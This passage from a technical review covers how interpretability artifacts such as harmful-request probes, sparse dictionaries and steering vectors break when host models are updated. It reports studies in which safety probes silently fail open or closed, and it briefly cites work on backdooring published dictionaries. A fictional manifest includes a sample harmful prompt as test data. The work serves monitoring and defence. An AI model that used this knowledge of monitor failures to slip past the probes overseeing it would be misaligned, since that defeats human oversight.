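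SAELens stores some of the necessary facts with each dictionary. The configuration includes the width, and the metadata includes the model's name, the hook point, the context size and, for some dictionaries, the hook point's name in Transformers. If a user lets SAELens attach the dictionary to the model, the library can find the hook point. Users who collect activations another way have to look it up. The usage guide doesn't list a revision hash among the fields. Until version 6, loading a dictionary also returned its configuration separately. Users now have to look for it inside the loaded object, so fewer of them probably read it.

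Neuronpedia shows similar fields on its website, and at least one is misleading. The panel for Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists the dataset as a version of the Pile, a public text collection, but Google trained that dictionary on private text. Neuronpedia presumably took the example texts it shows for each direction from the Pile.

Model cards vary widely in detail. The card for *SAEs-BrainMap* links to a paper and some code but omits the host model, layer and scaling. The three below are much better, but all still have gaps.

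| | Gemma Scope 2, 4B instruction-tuned | *REINS-SAE* | *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host model | Named, with a contradiction | Named | Named |
| Host revision hash | No | No | No |
| Layer numbering | No | Only through file names | Yes, with code |
| Scaling | No | Type only | Yes, for each file |
| First token | No | No | No |
| Chat template | No | No | No |
| Precision | No | Yes | Yes |
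| Training text | No | Yes | Yes |
| Test inputs with expected results | No | No | No |

The Gemma card by McDougall and colleagues looks like a template copied between repositories. It says the dictionaries belong to the 4B instruction-tuned model, then a few lines later to the 270-million-parameter pretrained one. Software would catch a mix-up over size, but not one between the pretrained and instruction-tuned 4B models. The sample code tries to load layer 12 from a set that covers only layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. The technical paper fills several gaps in the card by explaining how the layers are numbered, that the files need no scaling and which text the dictionaries were trained on, but a user has to know to look there.

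*REINS-SAE* uses activations normalized by "Global RMS", which means dividing them by one constant for the whole dataset. The card's list of what each file contains doesn't include that constant. Its makers may have built it into the weights, as Google did, but a user would have to read the code or experiment to find out.

The OLMo card is the most complete of the three and includes a machine-readable list of its files. Its maker confirmed that the exported numbers matched the originals exactly, then ran 256 real activations through the layer 31 dictionary and reported that the results were finite. The second check only tests for crashes, since random numbers or activations from the wrong layer would also pass it.

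### A manifest for a fictional probe

A short text file could hold everything these cards leave out. The example below, with shortened hashes, is for an invented probe that flags harmful requests to an invented model, Heron-8B.

```
artifact:   harmful-request-probe, version 2.1.0
file:       probe.safetensors
sha256:     7c1e90...

host model
  repository:     example-lab/heron-8b-instruct
  revision:       4f0b9d...
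  variant:        instruction-tuned
  width:          4096

hook point
  place:          residual stream after the whole layer
  layer:          18, counting from 0
  Transformers:   hidden_states entry 19
  preprocessing:  none (no folding, no centering)

input
  tokenizer:      from the host revision above
  chat template:  from the host revision above, no system prompt
  first token:    one start-of-text token, left out of the average
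  combine:        mean activation over all other tokens
  longest input:  4096 tokens

probe
  scaling:        subtract "mean", divide by "std" (both in the file)
  precision:      model bfloat16, probe float32
  threshold:      1.50 (1% false positives on 20,000 harmless chats)
  training text:  6,000 labelled English chats, one message each
  software:       exact library versions in requirements.txt

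tests (score tolerance 0.02)                   tokens  length   score
  How do I boil an egg?                            19    58.4   -4.12
  Wie koche ich ein Ei?                            21    57.9   -3.96
  How do locksmiths open a door without a key?     22    60.2    1.41
  Write a text that tricks my gran into
    giving me her bank PIN.                        28    61.0    3.87
  long_letter.txt                                3912    59.3   -2.75
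```

"Length" is the length of the mean activation before scaling. The two columns before the score help a user find out what went wrong. If the token count is wrong, the likely causes are the tokenizer, the template or a second start-of-text token. If the count is right but the length is wrong, the user may have chosen the wrong layer, let the library process the weights, or left the first token in the average. If only the score is wrong, the probe file itself may be wrong, or somebody may have rotated the residual stream, which doesn't change lengths.

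The list includes the locksmith question because it scores just below the threshold, so a small upward drift will cause a false alarm. The German question tests the tokenizer on different text, and the letter tests long inputs.

The maker can choose the tolerance by running the tests on several kinds of hardware and allowing slightly more than the largest difference. They should then deliberately break each condition in turn and check that the tests fail. If reading layer 17 still gives scores within 0.02, the tests are too weak.

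Other artifacts need different expected results. For a dictionary, the file could list which directions are active on each input and by how much. An overall quality score would be a poor substitute because it can hide large errors. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* describes dictionaries that explain 99.96% of the variance in a model's activations but miss a third of the variance outside the dominant direction. For a steering vector, the file could give the probabilities of a few possible next tokens with and without steering, which are easier to compare than generated text.

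Passing these tests shows that the user has reproduced the maker's setup, but not that the probe is accurate. Five prompts cannot confirm a false-positive rate of 1%, but the maker measured that rate on 20,000 chats, and a user with the same setup and similar traffic can reasonably rely on it. A failure is harder to interpret. On an updated model the scores will nearly always move by more than 0.02, yet the probe may still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones well, and the user needs labelled prompts to check whether it does.

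### Version numbers

Most software has a three-part version number, such as 2.1.0, in which the first part goes up when existing code might stop working. This convention suits artifacts poorly because their results can change while the code keeps working. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, explains that the library needed a new first number because the maintainers had removed some functions and settings. The library's migration guide calls the end of automatic weight processing "the biggest behavioral change", but under the convention that change alone would not have required a new first number. Smaller releases can also affect results. In September 2025, SAELens (2025) went from version 6.12.2 to 6.12.3 to fix how it converted one older type of dictionary on loading, so presumably some people had been running those dictionaries incorrectly.

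The first number in an artifact's version should go up whenever the same text can get a different score, because users then need to check every threshold they have chosen. The second could go up when the maker adds tests or confirms that the old scores still hold on another revision of the host, and the third when only the documentation changes.

A model update requires a new version of the artifact if it changes the tokens, or changes the activations at the hook point for the same tokens. New weights and compression normally change the activations. A new default system prompt does too, because attention makes the activations at later tokens depend on earlier ones. But a model computes its layers in order, so if a developer retrains only layers 25 to 31, the activations at layer 18 stay the same for any given text, and a probe there needs no new version. A steering vector at layer 18 probably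 does need one, because its effect depends on how the later layers process the change it makes.

With an open model, anyone can see that the revision hash has changed and rerun the tests. With a closed model, users depend on the developer to announce changes. Ideally, the developer would give a new identifier to every change to the weights, compression, tokenizer or template, including changes too small for a new product name, and would report any change to the width, the number of layers or the coordinates. Developers who consider some of this secret could instead run the published tests before each release and publish the new scores, which reveal very little about the model. Outsiders would still have to trust that the developer tested the model it actually serves.

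### Checking the file itself

The sha256 line in the manifest is a fingerprint that anyone can recompute from the probe file. Changing a single number in the file changes the fingerprint, so it is good for catching damaged downloads and mixed-up versions. It is weaker against an attacker, because someone who can replace the file on a website can often replace the fingerprint listed next to it.

A digital signature helps with this, because producing a valid one takes a secret key that the maker keeps elsewhere. Hugging Face supports signatures on uploads and marks valid ones as "verified"; the label appears next to a commit in Google's *gemma-scope-9b-it-res*. The label shows who uploaded the files but not how they made them. To learn that, users need a provenance record of the training code, the data and the host revision, ideally detailed enough for somebody else to repeat the training and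 compare results. Probes are cheap enough to train that people could do this, but few outsiders could afford to do it for Gemma Scope 2.

These precautions are worthwhile because *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone can tamper with a published dictionary while its usual quality scores change little. The file format also matters. *REINS-SAE* uses PyTorch's format, which can run hidden code on a user's computer if they open a malicious file with the wrong settings. The OLMo dictionaries use safetensors, which stores only numbers and their labels.

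## What happens to probes when the model is updated

When a developer updates a model, whoever runs a probe on it can retrain the probe, repair it or leave it alone. Leaving it alone takes no work and causes no error message, so it is probably the most common choice. Two studies from 2026 measured how accurate unchanged probes are after an update. Duan checked whether old probes still ranked prompts correctly. Shire and Kim checked whether an old threshold still produced the same rate of false alarms. It often didn't, even after updates that barely affected the ranking.

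### How often the ranking gets worse

Duan trained linear probes on two open chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B, for four tasks:

- Harmfulness probes separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.
- Privacy probes detect personal information in a text.
- Refusal probes separate unsafe requests from safe ones that use the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?"
- High-stakes probes separate invented prompts about serious situations from matched prompts about minor ones.

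Each probe read the last token of the prompt at one of six layers. Duan trained five copies of each probe on different samples of the training data.

Duan then tested the probes, unchanged, on updated versions of the models. Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. The other seven used LoRA, a cheap kind of fine-tuning that leaves each original weight matrix W alone and learns a correction to it:

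W' = W + BA

B and A are long, thin matrices, so at the size Duan used, the correction to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix takes about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Three LoRA updates trained the model, one on general instructions, one on refusing unsafe requests, and one on removing personal information from text. Three more updates merged those same corrections into W. The last, called QLoRA, trained a correction on top of a quantized model.

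The study compares the probe's AUROC before and after the update for every combination of model, task, update, layer and copy. Duan calls each combination a cell, and there were 2,520 of them. Duan counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a big drop, and treated any probe that ended below 0.70 as no longer usable.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
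| Quantization (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations (W8A8) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

According to Duan, the gap exists because quantization is designed to preserve what the model computes and fine-tuning is not. But none of these five methods rotates the residual stream the way QuaRot does, so the good results for quantization don't extend to compression methods that do.

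The same probes failed under LoRA and merged LoRA, which give the model practically the same weights. This suggests that the change in the weights caused the failures and that how the software applied it hardly mattered. QLoRA did more harm than ordinary LoRA, even though its form of quantization, NF4, did little harm alone.

The cells come from only two models and a handful of fine-tuning runs, so the study is smaller than the number of cells suggests. When Duan trained the safety correction with three random seeds, the median change in AUROC differed by up to 0.024 between runs. That variation is far too small to explain the gap between quantization and fine-tuning, but the exact percentages could be quite different on other models.

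Results also differed greatly by task. Privacy probes had big drops in 57% of their cells, compared with 36% for harmfulness probes, 21% for high-stakes probes and 8% for refusal probes. These figures include quantization, so they understate the effect of fine-tuning. Quantization caused only 16 big drops across all four tasks, so fine-tuning caused at least 344 of the 360 big drops in privacy probes. That means more than four in five of the 420 fine-tuning cells for privacy probes had a big drop.

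Duan suggests that personal details may occupy directions along which activations vary little, so fine-tuning displaces them easily. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates also retrained how the model handles personal information. But refusal probes mostly survived fine-tuning on refusals, so retraining a behavior doesn't always break the probe that monitors it.

A small fall in AUROC can accompany a larger loss at the low false-positive rates where probes operate. For high-stakes probes, the median fall in AUROC was 0.014, but the share of high-stakes prompts they caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by about 12 percentage points. The threshold is reset to give a 1% false-positive rate on the updated model, so this loss comes only from changes in how the probes rank prompts. The measure is noisy because Duan's test sets had at most about 150 negative examples each, and 1% of that is one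 or two prompts.

### The signal usually moves and does not disappear

An old probe could fail because the updated model no longer represents the property the probe detects, or because the model represents that property in a different direction. To find out which, Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cells. The new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the updated models still represented the property. Tsatsos also found that probes trained on successor models did slightly better than the original probes had done on the original models, by 0.003 to 0.052.

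Retraining requires labelled prompts from somebody. Realignment avoids this by translating the new activations into the old model's coordinates:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through both models and record the activations h_old and h_new at the probe's hook point.
2. Find the matrix A that makes A·h_new as close as possible to h_old, usually by minimizing the sum of ‖h_old − A·h_new‖² over the prompts.
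3. From then on, multiply each new activation by A before giving it to the old probe.

For the two-dimensional probe whose model rotated by 70 degrees, A would learn to rotate the activations back by 70 degrees.

Duan tested realignment on 216 cells. Of these, 105 did not need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.70. This is a lenient standard, but typical results were much better. Privacy probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. As controls, Duan matched activations from different prompts or used a random rotation as the map, and both made the probes much worse.

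Realignment needs the old model's activations as well as the new one's. A developer can easily get them by keeping the old weights, but an outsider with only the probe file and access to the current version can't realign the probe unless somebody saved the old activations. The probe's maker could publish them with the prompts. For 1,000 prompts at a width of 4,096, they take up about 16 megabytes.

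Duan also trained a model to predict which probes an update would damage, using only facts available before anyone tests the updated model, such as the layer, the task, the type of update and how well the probe originally separated its classes. Using its predictions to choose which 30% of the cells to recheck caught up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than simpler methods did. Its advantage was smallest for models absent from its training data. A company with hundreds of probes might find this useful, but someone with one or two can just test them.

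### Why a good ranking can hide a bad threshold

Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 for harmless prompts, a mean of 2.5 for harmful ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The probe's AUROC is about 0.96. If the operator sets the threshold at 2.33, the probe flags 1% of harmless prompts and 57% of harmful ones.

If an update adds 1 to every score, the threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above the average harmless prompt, and 9.2% of harmless prompts reach it. AUROC stays the same because the order of the scores does, as in the earlier example with six prompts.

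| Change to every score | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.04% | 20% | 0.96 |
| None | 1% | 57% | 0.96 |
| +1 | 9.2% | 88% | 0.96 |

Shire and Kim tested how far this happens with real updates. They trained linear probes for harmful prompts, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then applied the same probes and thresholds to 16 public updates of open models with up to 9 billion weights. They used the layer that worked best on the old model and averaged activations over tokens. They said a probe had failed closed if an update at least doubled its false-positive rate, and failed open if the update at least halved it.

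The first phase had seven updates. Six went from a pretrained model to its chat version, and one went from the pretrained Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B. Two of the seven were also tested on a second set of prompts, making nine tests in total. The probe failed closed in eight of them. The second phase had nine updates, nearly all between chat models or between stages of a chat model's training. The probe failed closed in two of these and failed open in one.

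Here are seven of the 18 tests:

| Update | Change in false-positive rate | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, pretrained to chat | × 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, pretrained to chat | × 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained to chat | × 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | × 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
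| OLMo 2 7B, pretrained to first chat stage | × 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| OLMo 2 7B, last stage of chat training | × 1.06 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | × 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the Mistral test at the top of the table, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table's 17.4 is higher than the ratio of those two numbers because Shire and Kim averaged the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the prompts.) The probe's AUROC fell by 0.0058, the largest change in any of the 18 tests. None of these probes was stale by Duan's criteria.

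All ten probes that failed closed also caught more harmful prompts than before, so an operator who checked only for missed attacks might think the update had improved the probe. The failure in the last row is more dangerous because the probe caught only 37% of harmful prompts, down from 74%, but also raised fewer false alarms, so nobody would have complained.

Many of the new false alarms will probably affect people who ask innocent questions that use alarming words. At one layer of Mistral-7B, the probe went from flagging 5% of such prompts to flagging 48%. Tsatsos found a smaller increase when moving probes from pretrained models to reasoning models trained from them. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful before the move, and 38% to 68% after it.

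Activation similarity is a poor guide to whether a probe will still work after an update. For the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, Shire and Kim used a common measure of how similarly two models arrange the same prompts, where 1 means identical. The score never fell below 0.993 at any layer they tested, yet the false-positive rate tripled. They also tried more flexible probes, replacing the linear ones with small neural networks, but seven of the nine first-phase tests still failed closed.

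### How far to trust the false-alarm results

The results look much worse in the first phase than in the second, but the phases also differed in input format. In the first phase, Shire and Kim gave every model raw text without a chat template, to keep the input the same across the update. Chat models almost never see such text in real use. In the second phase, the chat models got their templates, but three of the updates also changed the input, for example by adding a default system message. It is therefore hard to tell whether turning a pretrained model into a chat model is unusually bad for thresholds, or whether the text format caused much of the difference.

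The choice of tokens a probe reads also affects how it fails after an update. Shire and Kim repeated the second phase with probes that read only the last token of the templated prompt. The update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 chat models had made the original probe fail closed, but it made the new one fail open. The repeat also used newly chosen layers and training settings, so the tokens may not be the only cause.

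A 1% threshold set on 1,000 harmless prompts depends on roughly the ten highest scores, so its true false-positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7% before any update. Shire and Kim tested whether updates pushed the rate further from its target than this chance variation would. Among the seven first-phase updates on their main prompt set, only the Mistral and Gemma 2 updates clearly did so at the 1% target. At a 5% target, six of the seven did.

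A looser false-positive target makes the relative change smaller. In the worked example, the same shift of one standard deviation raises a 5% false-positive rate to about 26%, a fivefold increase, compared with ninefold at a 1% target. In Shire and Kim's tests, five of the 18 probes failed closed and one failed open at 5%, compared with ten and one at 1%.

When Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B themselves with LoRA, the median change in AUROC was about −0.009, while Duan's was −0.037. Bakker and Louizos also measured larger losses, averaging 0.05 to 0.10 for ordinary probes after LoRA, although their anchor-based probes held up better. Shire and Kim say they can't explain the difference, because the studies used different models, tasks and fine-tuning data.

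Two differences in method probably contributed. Duan's figures combine six layers, both good and bad, while Shire and Kim's main figures come from the best layer. At other layers, their drops reached 0.106. Duan's probes also read only one token. When Shire and Kim's probes did too, an update that had slightly improved AUROC instead lowered it by 0.048, almost what Duan counts as a big drop. Averaging over tokens at a well-chosen layer may therefore help a probe's ranking hold up after updates, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

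### The scores shift and spread out

In the example with normal distributions, the scores only shift. An update can also stretch or compress them. Shire and Kim found that these two changes explain most of the damage to thresholds. If the harmless prompts' scores had mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it, their two-moment model converts each old score x into

x' = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

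and counts how many of the converted scores reach the threshold. ("Moments" is the statistical term for quantities like these.) If the result matches the real false-positive rate, the update must have moved harmless scores mostly as a group, without reordering the highest ones much.

The modelled change usually matched the real one. They recorded predictions for the second phase in their own repository before they had any scores from it, covering seven layers for each of the nine updates. The modelled change was within a factor of 1.5 of the real one in 57 of the 63 cases. Many of those cases were easy because little had changed, but the model was also this accurate in 17 of the 22 where the rate had moved substantially. A version that allowed only a shift was this accurate in 9 of the 22, so the stretch matters too.

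This model explains a change after the fact, because it estimates the false-positive rate on a set of prompts from the new scores of those same prompts. The practical version uses harmless prompts that the operator saved when setting the threshold. For example, suppose the fictional Heron-8B probe has a threshold of 1.50, and its stored harmless chats had an average score of −2.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The threshold was then 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and about 1% of a normal distribution lies above that point. After an update, the same chats average −1.0 with a standard deviation of 1.8. The threshold is now (1.5 + 1.0)/1.8 = 1.39 standard deviations above the mean, so the estimated false-positive rate is 8.2%. The check raises a warning whenever the estimate has at least doubled or halved.

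Nobody has to label anything new for this. Across 156 combinations of update, prompt set and layer from the first phase, here is how the check compared with three alternatives:

| Check | Damaged thresholds it caught | Undamaged thresholds it cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, using Duan's criteria | 2% | 100% |
| Estimated false-positive rate | 92% | 90% |
| Counting stored prompts above the threshold | 94% | 89% |
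| General test for any change in the scores | 97% | 54% |

Simple counting did about as well as the estimate, without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. The general test warned about nearly half of the harmless updates, so an operator would soon learn to ignore it. The AUROC check needs old labelled prompts, both harmful and harmless, while the other checks use only harmless ones. The operator also has to run known harmful prompts through the new model to find out how many attacks the probe now misses.

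The kind of fine-tuning also affects how far the scores move. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on either general instructions or a safety dataset, for the same number of steps. After 25 steps of safety training, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times for general instructions. Longer training didn't make the rate worse. They ran each version once, so the exact numbers may be partly due to chance.

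Their measurements suggest that safety training moved harmless prompts towards the probe's "harmful" side. Nearly all of the movement was at right angles to the probe's direction and had no effect on its score. In the probe's rescaled coordinates, the average activation at one layer moved about 51 units after 25 steps, but only about 2 units along the probe's direction. This small shift was still enough to raise the false-positive rate considerably.

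### Repairing the threshold

The simplest repair is to run the stored harmless prompts through the updated model and choose a new threshold that flags 1% of them. In the nine first-phase tests, this brought the false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The repair requires one pass of 1,000 prompts and no retraining.

Resetting the threshold doesn't guarantee the old detection rate. Before the update, the Mistral probe caught 40% of harmful prompts. After the update, it caught 79% but also flagged 15% of harmless ones. With the new threshold, it caught 35% of harmful prompts. In most of the other first-phase tests, detection stayed close to its original level or rose above it.

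The stored prompts also have to resemble the ones the probe will see. Anyone who publishes a probe therefore has a reason to include the harmless prompts used to set its threshold, along with the handful of test prompts. Publishing only the old scores doesn't help, because the user has to run the prompts again.

Live traffic is plentiful, but using it instead can produce a badly wrong threshold. One method sets the threshold so that the probe flags the same share of all traffic as it did before the update. If harmful prompts rise from 1% to 5% of traffic in the meantime, the threshold must rise to keep that share constant. In Shire and Kim's tests, the probes then caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts.

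Another repair is to recalculate the mean and standard deviation that many probes use to rescale each coordinate. This worked fairly well with the balanced prompts used to train the probe, leaving false alarms at 1.0 to 1.7 times their target. With live traffic, where 1% of prompts were harmful, false alarms were 5 to 24 times their target, and the repair was usually worse than doing nothing. The original mean came from data that was half harmful, so harmless prompts lay well to one side of it. A mean taken from mostly harmless traffic puts those prompts in the middle, which raises their scores towards the threshold.

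Realignment, which tries to restore the old activations, often failed to repair the threshold in Shire and Kim's tests. They fitted the realignment matrix A on 1,000 stored harmless prompts in two ways. The ridge method allows any matrix but penalizes large entries, because 1,000 prompts aren't enough to determine nearly 17 million numbers. The Procrustes method allows only rotations and reflections. They tested both methods on 27 cases, nine from each of their two groups of public updates and nine from their own fine-tunes. They counted the threshold as repaired if the false-positive rate came within a factor of 1.5 of its target. The ridge method failed in all 27 cases and the Procrustes method in 13.

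Neither method made any of the rankings stale, so these failures don't contradict Duan's 111 successful repairs, which were judged by AUROC. Realignment minimizes the average error over thousands of coordinates, whereas the false-positive rate depends on the highest 1% of scores along one direction. A small leftover shift or stretch affects harmful and harmless prompts similarly, so it hardly changes their order but can move a large share of the harmless ones across the threshold. After the Procrustes repairs, the two-moment model accounted for the remaining error in every case.

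The ridge method has an extra weakness, because its penalty tends to make the predicted activations less varied than the real ones. If the scores keep the same mean but only 80% of their spread, a threshold that was 2.33 standard deviations from the mean is now 2.91 from it, and false alarms fall from 1% to about 0.2%. Shire and Kim considered this explanation, but they wrongly predicted how much each method would shrink the scores, so shrinkage is at best part of the answer. Whatever the cause, anyone who realigns a probe should remeasure the false-positive rate and probably reset the threshold.

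### Successive stages of training

After pretraining a modern chat model, developers usually fine-tune it on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and gets rewards. Shire and Kim describe several anonymous papers from October 2026 that study how changes like these affect probes.

*The Base Case* (2026) is the closest to Shire and Kim's work. It covers the open models OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, with thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate. Rankings again held while thresholds drifted, and the thresholds drifted less when the updated model had already been through later training than when it had only been pretrained. This agrees with Shire and Kim's second phase, where the later training stages of OLMo 2 and a Llama-based model left the false-positive rate between 0.78 and 1.06 times its old value. It also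 makes it less likely that text format explains everything in their first phase. Resetting the threshold worked only with harmless inputs like those originally used to set it.

*Fighting the Drift* (2026) compared old probes with newly trained ones across the training stages of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Most of the gap between them appeared after the first stage, which uses example answers. Reinforcement learning may change activations less. Tsatsos found that some models trained from a pretrained model by reinforcement learning alone had activations almost identical to the original's, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998. In *Fighting the Drift*, realignment closed much of the gap but sometimes made a probe worse.

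*Rankings Survive, Scales Drift* (2026) covers probes that predict the mistakes of models that process both images and text. There, too, later training mostly shifted all the scores together. The paper also proves that no correction based only on unlabelled scores can make a probe's probabilities accurate after every possible update. If the average score rises, for example, the update may have shifted every score, or the model may be making more mistakes, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which happened. Resetting a false-positive rate avoids this problem because the operator already knows that the stored prompts are harmless.

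*Frozen Input-Harm Probes Under Compression* (2026) shows that compression can affect probes more than it did in Duan's tests. After pruning that removed two of every four weights, probes flagged fewer prompts at their old thresholds, and subtracting the compressed model's average activation recovered most of the lost detections. A probe could also keep a good AUROC on a compressed model that had become less willing to refuse harmful requests, so its success at recognizing those requests didn't indicate how the model would respond to them.

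### Probes in a live service

Kramár and colleagues chose a single threshold for each of their Gemini probes by minimizing a weighted average of its error rates, in which the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as the rate of missed attacks. Their selected probe flagged 0.7% of short, ordinary prompts. If an update multiplied that rate by 15, as in the worst of Shire and Kim's tests, the probe would flag about 10% of such prompts. Shire and Kim don't claim that this has happened at Google or anywhere else, and their study assumes that the probe stays the same when the model is replaced.

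In their main tests, Kramár and colleagues varied the inputs but used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their simplest linear probe missed 14% of short attack prompts but 99% of attacks hidden in very long ones, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The probe averages its score over all tokens, so a 100-token request in a prompt that long makes up about 0.01% of the result. Probes that used the score of the highest-scoring stretch of text did far better, and the one selected missed 3%. An operator who resets a threshold after an update therefore needs stored prompts of realistic lengths, because a threshold that is right for short chats may be wrong when a user pastes in a whole codebase.

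Kramár and colleagues also tested a way to use a large model as a second check with less computation. The probe classifies prompts that score above an upper threshold or below a lower one, and passes the uncertain ones in between, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. An update that shifted the scores could send many more prompts to the large model, which operators could at least notice from the higher computing bill. A downward shift could instead push attacks below the lower threshold, so the large model would never check them.

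## What happens to sparse dictionaries and steering vectors when the model is updated

Checking an old probe on an updated model takes one set of labelled prompts. A sparse dictionary can have 262,000 directions, each with its own explanation, and nobody has labelled examples for all of them. So researchers usually test an old dictionary by measuring how well it rebuilds the new model's activations. Dictionaries often pass that test even when many of their directions now switch on for different text. The studies below provide only indirect evidence about steering vectors.

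### Four ways to measure the damage

Reconstruction error compares the real activation h with the rebuilt one h'. Most studies report it as the share of variance that the dictionary leaves unexplained:

unexplained variance = Σ‖h − h'‖² / Σ‖h − m‖²

Here m is the average activation, and the sums run over many tokens. A perfect dictionary scores 0. One that always returned the average would score 1, and a worse one would score above 1.

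Loss recovered measures how much those errors matter to the model. A researcher replaces h with h' as the model runs and records the prediction error (the loss), then does the same with zeros in place of h:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_dictionary) / (L_zero − L_clean)

This measure is generous, because replacing a whole layer with zeros damages the model so badly that almost any other replacement looks good by comparison. At a middle layer of Mistral-7B's chat version, L_clean is 1.70 and L_zero is 10.37, so a dictionary that raised the loss to 2.13 would still score 95%. But the model's perplexity (roughly, its uncertainty expressed as a number of equally likely next tokens) would rise by about half.

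Counting the active directions per token is the cheapest check, for dictionaries where that number can vary.

After a model is updated, a direction in a sparse dictionary may no longer match its label. To check this without reading thousands of explanations, researchers run the same text through the old and new models, record how strongly the direction is active at each token, and compute the correlation between the two sets of values. A correlation near 1 means that the direction still responds to the same tokens.

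A low correlation is harder to interpret. A direction labeled "apologies" may still represent apologies, in which case the dictionary has detected a real change: the updated model prepares to apologize more often. Or the model may now represent something else along that direction, and the label is wrong. The numbers can look the same in both cases, so somebody has to read the new texts that activate the direction, or steer with it and observe the effect.

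The toy dictionary with directions for harm and cooking showed that a dictionary can rebuild an activation perfectly and still describe it wrongly. This can happen even when the activations look almost unchanged after an update. Suppose the dictionary has the constant b_dec = (10, 0, 0) and two directions, (0, 1, 0) for "cooking" and (0, 0, 1) for "harm". A prompt produces the activation (10, 1, 0) before the update and (10, 0, 1) after it. The dictionary rebuilds both perfectly with one active direction, and the cosine similarity between the two activations is 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. But the cosine similarity between the two lists of amounts, (1, 0) and (0, 1), is 0.

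### Fine-tuning

Researchers first tested whether sparse dictionaries still work after a model is updated in 2024, using three small open models and their chat versions. For Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, a dictionary trained on the pretrained model worked nearly as well on the chat version as one trained on the chat version itself, though in Mistral it needed more active directions. The comparison excluded activations with extremely large norms, which made up fewer than 1% of the total and occurred mostly at the first token and at line breaks. The dictionaries trained on the pretrained models reconstructed these activations so badly that the errors spread through the rest of the computation.

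The dictionary didn't transfer at all between the pretrained and chat versions of the first-generation Gemma 2B, probably because the chat version's weights are unusually far from the pretrained model's.

Another group then tried dictionaries on models fine-tuned for a single subject:

| | Mistral-7B to a mathematics version | First-generation Gemma 2B to a Python version |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of activations | 0.965 | 0.669 |
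| Unexplained variance | 32% → 42% | 3% → 1,127% |
| Loss added by the dictionary | 0.15 → 0.16 | 0.51 → 4.21 |
| Active directions per token | 83 → 90 | 54 → 85 |
| Average correlation of a direction's amounts | 0.96 | 0.39 |

In the Gemma case, nearly half the directions never switched on in the pretrained model, but almost all of them did in the Python version. The Python training may not have caused much of the failure, because the Python version was built from Gemma's chat version, where dictionaries already failed. About 10% of the sampled directions still had a correlation above 0.8, so a dictionary that fails as a whole may contain some usable directions, although a result that small could be noise.

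Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, ran a larger test on six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three layers each. They trained their own dictionaries on the pretrained models, with 65,536 directions, 100 of them active at a time. Moving from ordinary text to chat text raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, while moving from the pretrained model to the chat model added only another 2–3%. The Qwen models showed hardly any loss, perhaps because their pretraining data already contained many conversations.

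They then compared which directions were active in the two models, using only tokens where the models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. The overlap between the two sets of active directions (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) was between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 active directions in each model, the two had between 18 and 67 in common.

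Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly repurposes existing directions and creates few new ones. They argue that because the dictionary still reconstructs chat activations well, a change in which directions are active must reflect a change in the model. But the good reconstruction figures are averages over all tokens, while the overlap comes from the tokens that changed most. At those tokens, the dictionary's squared error was 30% to 70% of the squared distance between the two models' activations, so it captures something specific to the chat model but misses a good deal.

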